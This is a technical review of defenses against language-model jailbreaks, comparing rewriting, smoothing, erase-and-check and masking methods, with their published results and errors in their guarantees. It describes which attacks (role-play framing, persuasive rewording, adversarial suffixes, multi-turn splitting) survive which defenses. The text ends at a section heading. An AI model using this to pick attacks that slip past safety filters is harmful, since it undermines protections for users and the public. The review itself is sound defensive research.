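| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | MT-Bench score | Seconds per benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 96% | 6.80 | 42 |
| SmoothLLM | 8% | 24% | 76% | 5.89 | 128 |
| One paraphrase | 16% | 20% | 70% | 6.69 | 45 |
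| Back-translation | 2% | 6% | 4% | 6.34 | 87 |

Back-translation protected much better than the other defenses, especially against AutoDAN, but a single paraphrase harmed Vicuna's ordinary answers less. On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, back-translation lowered the MT-Bench score by only about 0.1, slightly less than paraphrasing did. Most of the extra time is spent generating the second response. Stopping that response after 20 tokens, which is enough to recognize a refusal, cut the time to 50 seconds and raised GCG's success rate only from 2% to 4%.

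All the attack success rates in this table are probably too low. The GPT-4 judge scored each response from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response scored 10, so a 9 counted as a successful defense.

### SemanticSmooth

SemanticSmooth combines rewriting with SmoothLLM's vote. It makes ten copies of the prompt, and the target model itself rewrites each copy in one of seven ways:

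- correcting spelling and grammar
- putting every verb in the past tense
- replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms
- translating the prompt into French, with a request to answer in English
- summarizing it
- paraphrasing it
- reformatting it under headings such as "task" and "requirement"

The vote works as in SmoothLLM, except that the judge sorts the answers into acceptances and refusals.

The table shows the published results for Vicuna 13B. In the rows for single rewrites, all ten copies use that rewrite. The first three result columns show attack success rates. AlpacaEval here compares answers with those of an older reference model, so these scores aren't comparable with those for RESTA.

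| Rewrite | GCG | PAIR | RandomSearch | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| Spelling | 16.7% | 56.7% | 54.7% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Past tense | 23.3% | 53.3% | 54.0% | 42.0% | 79.9% |
| Synonyms | 12.0% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 37.8% | 74.5% |
| Paraphrase | 15.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Translation | 10.7% | 49.3% | 48.7% | 30.1% | 65.7% |
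| Reformatting | 6.7% | 31.3% | 35.3% | 35.8% | 60.1% |
| Summary | 5.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Random mix | 8.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned policy | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Single rewrites that change the prompt more tend to stop more attacks and do more damage to ordinary answers. Summaries stop the most attacks, while spelling correction does the least damage. A random mix of rewrites still does much of the damage but stops fewer attacks than summaries.

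The learned policy avoids this trade-off by treating prompts differently. It is a small network that reads a prompt and assigns a probability to each of the seven rewrites, and each copy then draws its rewrite from those probabilities. Training maximizes

E[−JUDGE(F(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(F(T(x)))]

where E is an average over training prompts and random draws, x′ is an attack prompt, x is a benign prompt, T is a rewrite drawn from the policy, and F is the model. JUDGE is 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a refusal, and CORRECT is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The policy therefore scores well when the model refuses attacks and answers benign prompts correctly.

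According to the 2024 preprint, the trained policy mostly summarizes or reformats attacks, while it mostly corrects the spelling of benign prompts or puts them in the past tense. In effect, it has learned to detect attacks, and it rewrites heavily only when a prompt looks like one. This presumably does the most harm to users whose harmless prompts resemble jailbreaks, such as people writing long role-plays, and the benign benchmarks probably contain few such prompts.

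The training set had only 150 prompts, 50 each from GCG, PAIR and IFEval. The test prompts were different but came from the same sources, which may make the policy look better than it is in those three columns. The RandomSearch and AlpacaEval columns are better evidence because the policy wasn't trained on either, and it still beat every other rewrite on both.

Results on other models were mixed. On Llama 2, the policy cut PAIR's success rate from 83.3% to 27.3%, but IFEval accuracy fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 76.0% to 6.7%, and IFEval accuracy fell only from 64.3% to 59.4%. The 6.7% figure looks too low. The preprint, which tested fewer harmful requests, reported 28% for PAIR against the defended GPT-3.5, and Lin and colleagues measured 24% when they ran SemanticSmooth as a baseline.

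SemanticSmooth is also slow, because the model has to write ten new prompts before it can answer them. On one GPU, SemanticSmooth with the learned policy took 51.4 seconds to handle a GCG prompt, compared with 7.8 for SmoothLLM with swaps and 0.7 with no defense. On four GPUs, it took 3.4 seconds. Using four GPUs instead of one would not normally make a program 15 times faster, so the two setups probably differed in other ways.

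### How a rewrite loses an instruction

One IFEval prompt asks for a poem about missing classes that has four labeled sections and ends with the exact phrase "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" The SemanticSmooth paper shows what several rewrites do to this request on Vicuna.

Spelling correction leaves the prompt unchanged, and the resulting poem has the labels and the required last line. The synonym rewrite changes that line to "Can I reclaim the funds expended on the classes I have missed?", and the poem ends with the changed line. The summary keeps the original closing question but omits the labels, and the poem omits them too. In a separate defense, GPT-3.5 paraphrases the prompt and turns the closing question into one about getting a refund. That poem ends with neither the original question nor the paraphrased one.

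The vote can't catch these mistakes, because none of the poems is a refusal. On IFEval, the learned policy does much better than the random mix (44.2% against 30.7%), probably because it mostly chooses light edits for prompts like this one.

Rewriting can also spoil a question's format. GPT-3.5 paraphrases cut Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA from 68.4% to 34.8%. Guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, so the lower score suggests that many paraphrased questions no longer led to a usable choice.

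### Disrupting first, then repairing

DR-Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids this loss for prompts that pass its vote, because the model answers their original wording. The method randomly edits copies of the prompt, repairs each copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites, and uses the repaired copies only to decide whether to refuse.

The idea comes from denoised smoothing, a defense for image classifiers that adds random noise to a picture and then cleans it before classification. Image classifiers perform poorly on very noisy pictures unless they were trained on noisy ones, and language models perform poorly on scrambled text for a similar reason. Repairing the scrambled prompt makes it readable to the model while keeping the randomness that breaks attacks.

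Repairing a prompt could undo the disruption, which would be good for a benign request. A GCG suffix is much harder to restore because a rewriter can't tell which random characters were there before. Fluent attacks fall in between, since a rewriter can often work out the missing words of a role-play from the rest of the text. Lin and colleagues argue that the rewrite doesn't undo the disruption because the edits affect a few words while the rewrite works on the whole prompt. Their evidence is thin and consists mainly of a few printed examples.

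Their ablation, a test that removes one part of the system to see what it contributes, gives these GCG success rates:

| Model | No defense | Disruption only | Disruption and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 95.2% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4% | 10.3% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5 is the most informative case, because disruption alone only halved the attack's success. But the ablation doesn't test repair without disruption. SemanticSmooth is close to a repair-only defense, and in Lin and colleagues' tests its learned policy reduced GCG's success on Vicuna to 2.2%. Repair alone may account for most of the protection. The choice of repairs also matters, since choosing them randomly gave DR-Smoothing an attack success rate of 3.4% on Vicuna rather than 0%.

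The ablation also covers only GCG, which a perplexity filter can stop with few drawbacks. In a separate test on Vicuna, character edits worked better against GCG, and word edits worked better against PAIR. GCG's success rate was 3% to 10% with character edits and 17% to 26% with word edits. PAIR's was 72% to 78% with character edits and 50% to 60% with word edits. DR-Smoothing mixes the two types of edit because an operator can't know which attack is coming.

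DR-Smoothing takes 7.7 seconds with ten copies and 1.6 with two, compared with 0.7 without a defense. That leaves very little time for writing the repaired prompts. These times are also hard to reconcile with the 51 seconds reported for SemanticSmooth, though that test used a larger model.

The faster two-copy setting kept GCG's success at or below 1%. But ties count as refusals, so a prompt passes only if the model accepts both copies. If the model wrongly refuses 5% of the repaired copies of a benign prompt, the user gets a refusal about 10% of the time with two copies. With ten copies, it takes at least five wrong refusals, which happens less than once in 10,000 tries. Lin and colleagues report only attack success for the two-copy setting, so its effect on benign users is unknown.

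### When a faithful rewrite preserves the attack

Wang and colleagues give an example of a persuasive attack that survives paraphrasing. A prompt generated by PAIR cast GPT-3.5 as a criminal mastermind planning a theft and dictated the start of its reply. A paraphrase changed "mastermind" to "strategist" and reworded the rest, but it kept the role, the task and the dictated opening, and GPT-3.5 complied. Back-translation reduced the prompt to "Steal from a high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused.

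The same weakness shows up in the results for PAP, an attack that rewords harmful requests to make them more persuasive. PAP succeeded against GPT-3.5 92% of the time with no defense, 80% with SmoothLLM, 62% with paraphrasing and 30% with back-translation. Paraphrasing can even help the attacker. With one handwritten template, Vicuna complied more often when the prompt was paraphrased than with no defense.

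Rewrites that remove the framing do better. In one SemanticSmooth example, a PAIR prompt asks Vicuna, as a detective, to explain how a poisoner might have escaped notice. Vicuna kept responding as the detective after spelling correction, tense changes, synonym substitution, translation and paraphrasing. It refused after summarizing and reformatting, which both dropped the line assigning that role. This is one example, but it fits the table, where summarizing and reformatting were the best single rewrites against PAIR.

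*SRD-GUARD* (2026) is designed mainly for this kind of unwrapping. It rewrites a request several times to remove scenarios and assigned roles, and then several models score the original and the rewrites for risk from 0 to 10. The paper reports much better protection with a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. But context can also be what makes a request acceptable. A nurse's question about fatal doses may look dangerous once a rewrite removes the mention of a hospital. *SRD-GUARD* tries to keep context that is essential to the request, but the rewriter then has to judge which details are true, and an attacker can also claim to work in a hospital.

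Other jailbreaks, including some that Pratap and colleagues cover, split a harmful request into ordinary-looking questions over several turns. A rewriter that processes one message at a time would receive only a harmless question, with no disguise to remove.

### Mistakes by the rewriter

Rewriting adds a step that can fail. Llama 2 sometimes copied its input instead of transforming it, so the SemanticSmooth researchers gave it simpler input and told it not to answer the request or add explanations. They attribute the large drop in its scores on ordinary prompts to its poor understanding of these instructions. A rewriter that refuses requests can add protection, as GPT-3.5 did for Alpaca, but it can also refuse a harmless but borderline prompt that the target model would have answered.

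Back-translation seems less sensitive to the choice of second model. When GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or Vicuna made the guesses, the three attacks Wang and colleagues tested on Vicuna succeeded 2% to 8% of the time, and MT-Bench scores stayed between 6.16 and 6.42. A wrong guess also does limited damage, because it can cause a false refusal or let an attack through but can't change the wording of an answer.

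Most of these rewriters were models from 2023. Newer models follow instructions better and would probably make fewer of these mistakes, such as answering a prompt instead of paraphrasing it. A better rewriter would also reproduce a persuasive harmful request more accurately.

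## Erasing or masking parts of the prompt

Deleting words from a prompt is cruder than rewriting them, but its effect is easier to analyze. A rewriter's response to an unfamiliar attack is hard to predict, whereas deleting exactly the tokens an attacker added always leaves the original harmful request, which a safety filter can then check on its own. Because the defender doesn't know which tokens those are, these defenses try many deletions, either every one within some limit or a large random sample. This makes mathematical guarantees possible, but each deletion is another chance for the filter to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

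### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check. The simplest version assumes that the attacker only adds tokens to the end of a request, as GCG does.

1. The operator chooses d, the largest number of tokens to erase.
2. A safety filter reads the prompt as typed, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d.
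3. If the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts as harmful, the defense rejects the prompt. Otherwise the model answers the prompt as typed.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened texts is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, it also flags it among the shortened texts, so the defense is guaranteed to reject the attacked prompt.

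The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found the added tokens or what the attacker knows about the defense. The guaranteed detection rate is also easy to measure, because it equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. If the filter's output is partly random, the chance of detecting the attacked prompt is at least the chance of detecting the plain request.

Kumar and colleagues also calculated that a majority vote like SmoothLLM's, taken over the same shortened texts with d = 20, could guarantee protection against at most ten added tokens. The limit is often lower because a harmful request soon stops looking harmful as its own words are erased. They could reject a prompt on a single flag because they needed a guarantee only for harmful prompts, which attackers try to disguise as safe. Hardly anyone wants to make a safe prompt look harmful.

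### The number of checks

The same proof works for tokens added elsewhere if the defense tries every deletion that might remove them. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, the defense has to try deleting every block of up to d tokens. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, the defense has to try deleting every set of up to d tokens. The table shows the number of checks for a 36-token prompt, roughly an average harmful request from Kumar and colleagues' test set plus a 20-token attack.

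| Where the attacker adds tokens | d = 3 | d = 6 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 | 202 | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | 7,807 | 2.4 million | 55 billion |

For added suffixes, the number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. For one inserted block, it grows roughly in proportion to the length, and a 500-token prompt needs 9,811 checks at d = 20. For scattered tokens, the defense is practical only when d is very small. Kumar and colleagues tested this case with a small, fast filter on safe prompts averaging 14 tokens. Each prompt took 0.3 seconds at d = 2, 4.6 seconds at d = 4 and 28 seconds at d = 6. They knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens this way.

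### Results on AdvBench

Kumar and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 blunt harmful requests, and had ChatGPT write 520 safe ones. They tried two filters. One was Llama 2 with instructions to label each text "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, which they trained on 400 prompts of each kind and tested on the remaining 120. These are the results for suffixes of up to 20 tokens:

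| Filter | Harmful prompts certifiably detected | Safe prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 92% | 97% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 98% |

Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter itself. Without erasing, 12 added tokens were enough to get every harmful prompt past the filter. Erase-and-check gave the same filter a guarantee against every suffix of up to 20 tokens.

The results for safe prompts are less informative because the prompts were short and uncontroversial, such as requests to describe Marie Curie's life or Halloween traditions. For DistilBERT, 98% means that the defense wrongly rejected two of 120 prompts. Both filters were also set up to avoid flagging harmless fragments. Llama 2 was instructed to answer "not harmful" if a text was unclear or incomplete, and DistilBERT's training data included shortened safe prompts labeled as safe. Lin and colleagues list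 erase-and-check among the defenses that tend to refuse benign prompts.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m checks would be 1 − 0.999ᵐ, which is about 2% for 21 checks, 41% for 531 and 63% for 1,000. A filter that seems accurate on single prompts could therefore be unusable in versions of erase-and-check that need many checks.

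The errors aren't independent, because the shortened texts share most of their words. If each check has a 0.1% error rate, the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 checks could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the errors always occur together, to 100%, if they never do. In Kumar and colleagues' tests of scattered insertions, a 14-token prompt needs 6,476 checks at d = 6. If errors were independent at a 0.1% rate, the defense would reject nearly every safe prompt, but with DistilBERT it rejected one of 120. With Llama 2, which wasn't trained on fragments, accuracy on safe prompts fell faster than with DistilBERT as the number of checks grew.

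Sensitivity to particular words may explain some of the overlap in errors. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that newer filters still react to word patterns that resemble harmful content. If one word triggers a false alarm, every fragment containing that word may trigger it too, so checking more fragments adds few new errors. The same study found that filters already catch many published jailbreaks and recommended focusing on false positives. Erase-and-check makes false positives harder to reduce because it rejects a prompt if the filter flags any fragment.

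Erasing can also cause false alarms even when the filter makes no mistake. For example, erasing the last word and the question mark from "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves "How do I build a bomb", which the filter should flag. The guarantee requires this refusal because it covers every short suffix, including those that make a request harmless. A better filter can't fix this, and a larger d makes it more common.

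### Checking a random sample

Kumar and colleagues also proposed RandEC, which needs less computation because it checks the full prompt and only a random sample of the shortened texts. With d = 20 and 30% of the shortened texts sampled, it detected more than 90% of harmful prompts carrying GCG suffixes, in less than 0.03 seconds each. It can't reject more safe prompts than the full procedure, because it checks a subset of the same texts.

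RandEC has no guarantee, because its sample may not include the original request. A 30% sample includes it only 30% of the time, so a detection rate above 90% means that the filter must also have flagged many other shortened texts. For a typical prompt, the filter would have to flag about six of the 20 shortened texts. Many of those texts probably contained a partial suffix that no longer worked, so RandEC, like SmoothLLM, depends on adversarial suffixes being fragile. If a suffix still fooled the filter after losing some of its tokens, detection could fall toward 30%.

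Another variant, GreedyEC, repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the filter rate the text most harmful. After nine rounds, it detected over 94% of the attacked prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones. It requires the filter's numerical scores, but not the location of the tokens the attacker added.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers up to d tokens added to a request that the filter would catch on its own. Llama 2 missed 8% of the plain AdvBench requests, so erase-and-check guarantees nothing for those. The guarantee also doesn't cover reworded requests. A persuasive role-play, for example, contains no plain harmful request for erasing to uncover. The 100% figure for DistilBERT therefore applies to blunt requests similar to those in its training data.

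Pratap and colleagues tested this limit with the same persuasive prompts and models they used to test SmoothLLM. With erase-and-check, the mean attack success rate was 13.2%, compared with 13.3% without a defense. The rate was the same whether they erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

These figures fit the theory, but some details of the test are puzzling. A filter in front of a model can only add refusals, yet attack success rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 0% to 4% on Gemma 4. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 successful jailbreaks among cases in which every shortened version was "unsafe". If the filter assigned that label, erase-and-check as published would have blocked all 91. The test is therefore weak evidence that the defense helps little in practice, although the guarantee clearly doesn't cover such prompts.

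### The masking guarantee

Random masking can defend against tokens that an attacker replaces, as well as the added tokens that erase-and-check handles. It makes many copies of the prompt, hides a random selection of tokens in each, and runs a safety filter on every copy. It rejects the prompt if the share of copies that the filter flags, called the smoothed score, is above a threshold.

Suppose an attacker changes some tokens of a harmful request, and let P₀ be the share of random samples that contain none of the changed tokens. In those samples, the filter reads the same text as it would have without the attack, so it gives the same label. Only the other samples, a share of 1 − P₀, can change their label. The attack can therefore lower the score by at most 1 − P₀:

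attacked score ≥ original score − (1 − P₀)

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved this for image classifiers. In one test, they showed a classifier only 45 of the 784 pixels in each picture of a handwritten digit. It classified about 97% of the pictures correctly, and for more than half of the pictures they could guarantee that changing at most eight pixels would not change the answer.

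For text, the simplest scheme masks each token independently with probability β. If the attacker changes d tokens, the scheme masks all of them with probability P₀ = β^d. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives this form and shows that no stronger guarantee is possible if the original score is all that is known about the filter.

The certified radius is the largest number of changed tokens that a guarantee covers. If a request scores 0.99 and the threshold is 0.5, the score may fall by at most 0.49, so β^d must be at least 0.51. With 90% of tokens masked, 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, so the certified radius is six. With 50% masked, β^d is only 0.5 for a single changed token, so the radius is zero.

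| Tokens masked | Tokens left of 20, on average | Certified radius, score 0.99 | Certified radius, score 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 1 | 13 | 9 |

### Why short requests are hard to certify

Heavy masking gives larger radii only if the filter can still recognize a harmful request from the few tokens it sees. This works much better for some tasks than for others. *MaskPure* (2024) includes results for sorting news articles by topic. Masking 90% of the words gave a median certified radius of five words, with an accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 95.7% when half the words were masked. An article about sports has clues to its topic throughout, so a tenth of it is often enough. (The same results list a radius of one word at 40% and 50% masking, which the worst-case bound above doesn't allow. The calculation estimates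 one of its terms.)

A short harmful request may depend on two or three words. Chen and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the score. If hiding K particular tokens removes the harmful meaning, random masking hides all of them with probability β^K, so an accurate filter's score can't exceed 1 − β^K. With K = 2 and 90% masking, the limit is 0.19, well below a threshold of 0.5. For the score of 0.99 in the example above, K would have to be at least 44, so the harmful meaning would have to remain after any 43 tokens were hidden. The calculation of six certified changes at 90% masking is correct, but hardly any short request could score high enough for it to apply.

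Chen and colleagues therefore masked only 10% of tokens and set the threshold as low as 0.000046, which roughly means rejecting a prompt if one masked copy in 22,000 looks harmful. On 50 AdvBench requests, with a million samples for each, the mean certified radius was 2.00 tokens with GPT-4o as the filter and 1.82 with Llama 3 8B. They estimated by hand that these requests could lose 2.12 tokens on average before the harmful meaning might disappear, so there was little room for a larger radius. When they wrote each request five times in a row and masked 25% of the tokens, the mean radius with Llama 3 rose from 1.44 to 6.84.

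Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the mean radius to zero. This follows from the formula, because with 10% masking a single changed token can lower even a perfect score to 0.1. With a near-zero threshold, a few suspicious copies are enough to reject a prompt, so masking works much like erase-and-check and presumably carries a similar risk of false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using ordinary benign prompts but did not measure the false refusal rate on a separate set.

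They also tested a setting in which the attacker can change only tokens after the first ten. With 25% masking, the mean radius was 6.57 tokens on Llama 3, and with 100% masking it was infinite. Full masking leaves only the first ten tokens, which the attacker can't change, so the defense would treat a question about bombs and one about bomb shelters the same way if those tokens matched.

The masking bound covers replaced tokens, but GCG adds tokens, which lengthens the prompt. Deleting random tokens instead of masking them can account for added tokens, because two texts of different lengths can shrink to the same shorter text. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) use random deletion to certify text classifiers against any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements, deleting more tokens from longer texts. They report that the typical number of texts covered by a guarantee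 grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which is about five more edits for a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. They tested ordinary text classification, where meaning is usually spread more widely than in a harmful request.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Language models perform poorly when a prompt is missing many tokens. In February 2026, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* introduced Certified Semantic Smoothing, which addresses this by changing both the masking and the model.

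The defense masks a token by stopping all other tokens from attending to it. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when processing later ones. Because the masked token is neither deleted nor replaced, the remaining tokens keep their original positions and the input contains no unfamiliar symbol. Like RESTA, the defense changes only the user's part of the input.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on prompts with a random share of tokens masked, so that it would learn to distinguish harmful from harmless requests when given only part of the text. Their training data included 80% of AdvBench. In use, the model classifies many masked copies of a prompt, and the majority label becomes the final classification.

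The table shows attack success rates, benign accuracy and time per prompt. TAP is an automated attack that, like PAIR, produces fluent prompts.

| Defense | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | Benign accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Erase-and-check | 12.4% | 14.1% | – | 88.5% | 4.20 |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 74.3% | 2.10 |
| New defense, 70% of tokens kept | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 94.1% | 1.95 |
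| New defense, 50% kept | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 86.5% | 2.05 |
| New defense, 30% kept | 0.1% | 0.1% | – | 68.2% | 2.15 |

With 70% of tokens kept, the defense appears to stop almost every attack while lowering benign accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas SmoothLLM's character noise lowers it by 22 points. But only the new defense uses a model fine-tuned to recognize harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include that model without masking, so the fine-tuning alone may account for much of the protection.

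It is also unclear what "benign accuracy" measures. The paper describes it as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but one table gives a benign accuracy of 94.1% and another gives an MMLU accuracy of 67.9% for the same setting. The times also can't include certification, which used 100,000 masked copies of each prompt, far more than a model of this size could process in two seconds.

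### An error in the radius condition

The paper reports a mean certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG with 70% of tokens kept. That would be remarkable, given that Chen and colleagues certified about two tokens. AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens, so unless the count includes an attack string, the guarantee would hold even if almost the entire request were replaced.

The reported radii depend on a condition with an error in it. The defense compares the vote shares of two labels, refusal and compliance. An attack can lower the leading label's share by at most 1 − P₀ and raise the other's by the same amount. To be safe, the original gap between them must therefore be more than twice that:

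gap > 2 − 2P₀

Levine and Feizi's results give the same condition. But the theorem and the algorithm in the paper both print a weaker one:

gap > 1 − 2P₀

Suppose the leading label has 90% of the votes, so the gap is 0.8, and P₀ is 0.2. The printed condition certifies the decision because the gap is above the required 0.6. But 80% of the samples contain a token that the attacker changed, and all of those votes could flip, which could cut the leading label's share to 10%. The correct condition requires a gap above 1.6, which is impossible because a gap can't exceed 1.

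The last line of the paper's proof gives the correct condition, 2(1 − P₀), but substituting the formula for P₀ does not yield the theorem, as the paper claims it does. A later proposition in the paper also uses the correct form. With two labels, the printed condition guarantees only that the leading label keeps some votes, not a majority. The printed condition would be valid for a defense that rejects a prompt if any sample looks harmful, as erase-and-check does.

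When the defense keeps 70% of tokens, a single changed token gives P₀ = 0.3, so the correct condition requires a gap above 1.4. No model can reach that gap, so the defense certifies nothing at this setting. The next table compares the published median radii with the largest radius the correct condition allows for a long prompt and a unanimous vote.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Published median radius | Largest possible radius |
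|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

The printed condition doesn't explain all the published radii either. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, they establish a vote share of only about 99.993% at the paper's confidence level. With that vote share and 70% of tokens kept, the printed condition allows a radius of at most seven, which is below both the published median of eight and the mean of 14.6.

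The attack success rates don't depend on the condition, so they remain valid for the attacks tested. But the defense has no certificate at the setting the paper recommends. Certifying even two changed tokens would require hiding more than 70% of the prompt, which lowers the model's MMLU accuracy by at least 12 points.

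## What smoothing certificates prove

Several of these defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, but they rest on very different assumptions. The guarantees for SmoothLLM and DR-Smoothing give the probability that a vote stops an attack, on the assumption that random edits usually break it. Other guarantees hold for any attack that changes no more than a set amount of the input. These are much stronger, but the amount is small, and for language models the guarantees cover a safety filter's label rather than the text the model writes.

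### SmoothLLM's assumption

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. For a harmful request G with suffix S,

JUDGE(LLM([G; S′])) = 0 exactly when S′ differs from S in at least k places,

where S′ is any string of the same length as S.

Under this assumption, finding the chance α that one edited copy is safe becomes a counting problem. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the defense swaps M characters chosen at random. The copy is safe if at least k of the swaps land in the suffix:

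α = Σ C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

The published formula also accounts for random replacements that match the original character. With the 100-character alphabet that Robey and colleagues used, this happens 1% of the time and makes little difference. α then goes into the formula for the vote.

The calculation can't show that a real attack is k-unstable, or for which k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, using GCG and PAIR attacks on 500 harmful requests. Attack success fell quickly with the first few changed characters and then leveled off above zero. They fitted a curve of the form

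attack success after k changes = a·e^(−bk) + c

For GCG attacks on Llama 2 with swap perturbations, the fitted success rate after k changes is ae^(−bk) + c, where a is 0.292, b is 0.376 and c is 0.013. The fitted rate is 5.8% after five changes and 2.0% after ten, and it never falls below 1.3%. With patch perturbations, the minimum is 4.3%. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and leveled off at a higher value.

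A gradual decline is consistent with the k-unstable assumption, because the average would also decline gradually if every suffix had a sharp cutoff but the cutoffs varied. The floor is harder to reconcile with the assumption, although judging errors may account for some of it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the floor depends on how their judge handles each model's responses.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

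Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the sharp cutoff with a probability. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changed suffix characters still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. This gives a lower bound on the chance that one copy is safe:

α ≥ (1 − ε) × the chance that at least k changes land in the suffix

The bound assumes the worst about copies with fewer than k changes, namely that the attack always works on them.

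In the case study, an organization wants SmoothLLM on Llama 2 to stop at least 95% of GCG-style attacks. It accepts an ε of 0.05, and the fitted curve drops below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix. The defense changes 10% of the prompt, or 24 characters. On average, ten of these changes land in the suffix, and at least six land there 97.8% of the time. One copy is therefore safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93.

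Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough, but by their own formula the organization needs far fewer. Three copies stop the attack 98.6% of the time, and two stop it 99.5% of the time because a tie counts as safe.

The result depends much more on k than on the number of copies. The next table shows the guaranteed chance of a safe outcome, with the other numbers in the case study held fixed.

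| k | One copy | Three copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.9% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 82.0% | 91.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 55.3% | 58.0% | 74.5% |
| 12 | 24.2% | 14.8% | 6.9% |

If the attacker finds a suffix that still works after a few more changes than the guarantee assumes, the guarantee no longer holds, and adding copies can make the defense worse. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model excludes an attacker who adapts the suffix to the random edits.

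ε is also defined for a single suffix but measured by fitting a curve to averages over many prompts. This averaging can mislead, as it can with α. If 5% of suffixes always survive and the rest always break, the defense stops about 95% of attacks, not the 98.6% that the formula gives for three copies. Applying the formula properly requires estimating ε separately for each attack prompt, which is impossible for attacks that haven't happened yet.

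Another reason the guarantee fits PAIR poorly is that the formula divides a prompt into a plain request and a suffix. PAIR rewrites the whole prompt, so there is no clear suffix length to enter.

### DR-Smoothing's theorem

Lin and colleagues describe DR-Smoothing as a "guaranteed" defense. Their theorem applies to any defense that takes a majority vote over N independently altered copies. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that each copy gets a refusal with probability

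α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

Here ε is the chance that the whole defense fails, not the chance that one edited copy of an attack works. For the defense to succeed 95% of the time with ten copies, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.89.

The exact binomial calculation gives about 0.70, so this bound is not tight, although Lin and colleagues call it that. It is loose because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value. The bound can't guarantee 95% success with fewer than six copies, even if every copy always gets a refusal, so it gives no such guarantee for DR-Smoothing's faster two-copy setting.

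Like SmoothLLM's formula, the theorem takes the single-copy success rate, α, as given. It gives the success rate of a vote when α is 0.89, but doesn't establish whether α is that high for any actual attack. Against PAIR on Vicuna, the best version of DR-Smoothing still let 20% of attacks through. This is consistent with the theorem, because α was presumably too low for those prompts.

Lin and colleagues try to connect α to the share q of the prompt that the defense changes. They assume that

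α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

and call L a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant normally limits how fast a function can change, whereas this inequality requires refusals to rise at least at a certain rate. That is an extra assumption about the model and the attack. They then argue that repairing the edited text increases L, which would explain why DR-Smoothing beats SmoothLLM. They don't measure L, so their evidence for the advantage is still the attack tests.

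### The Gaussian certificate for images

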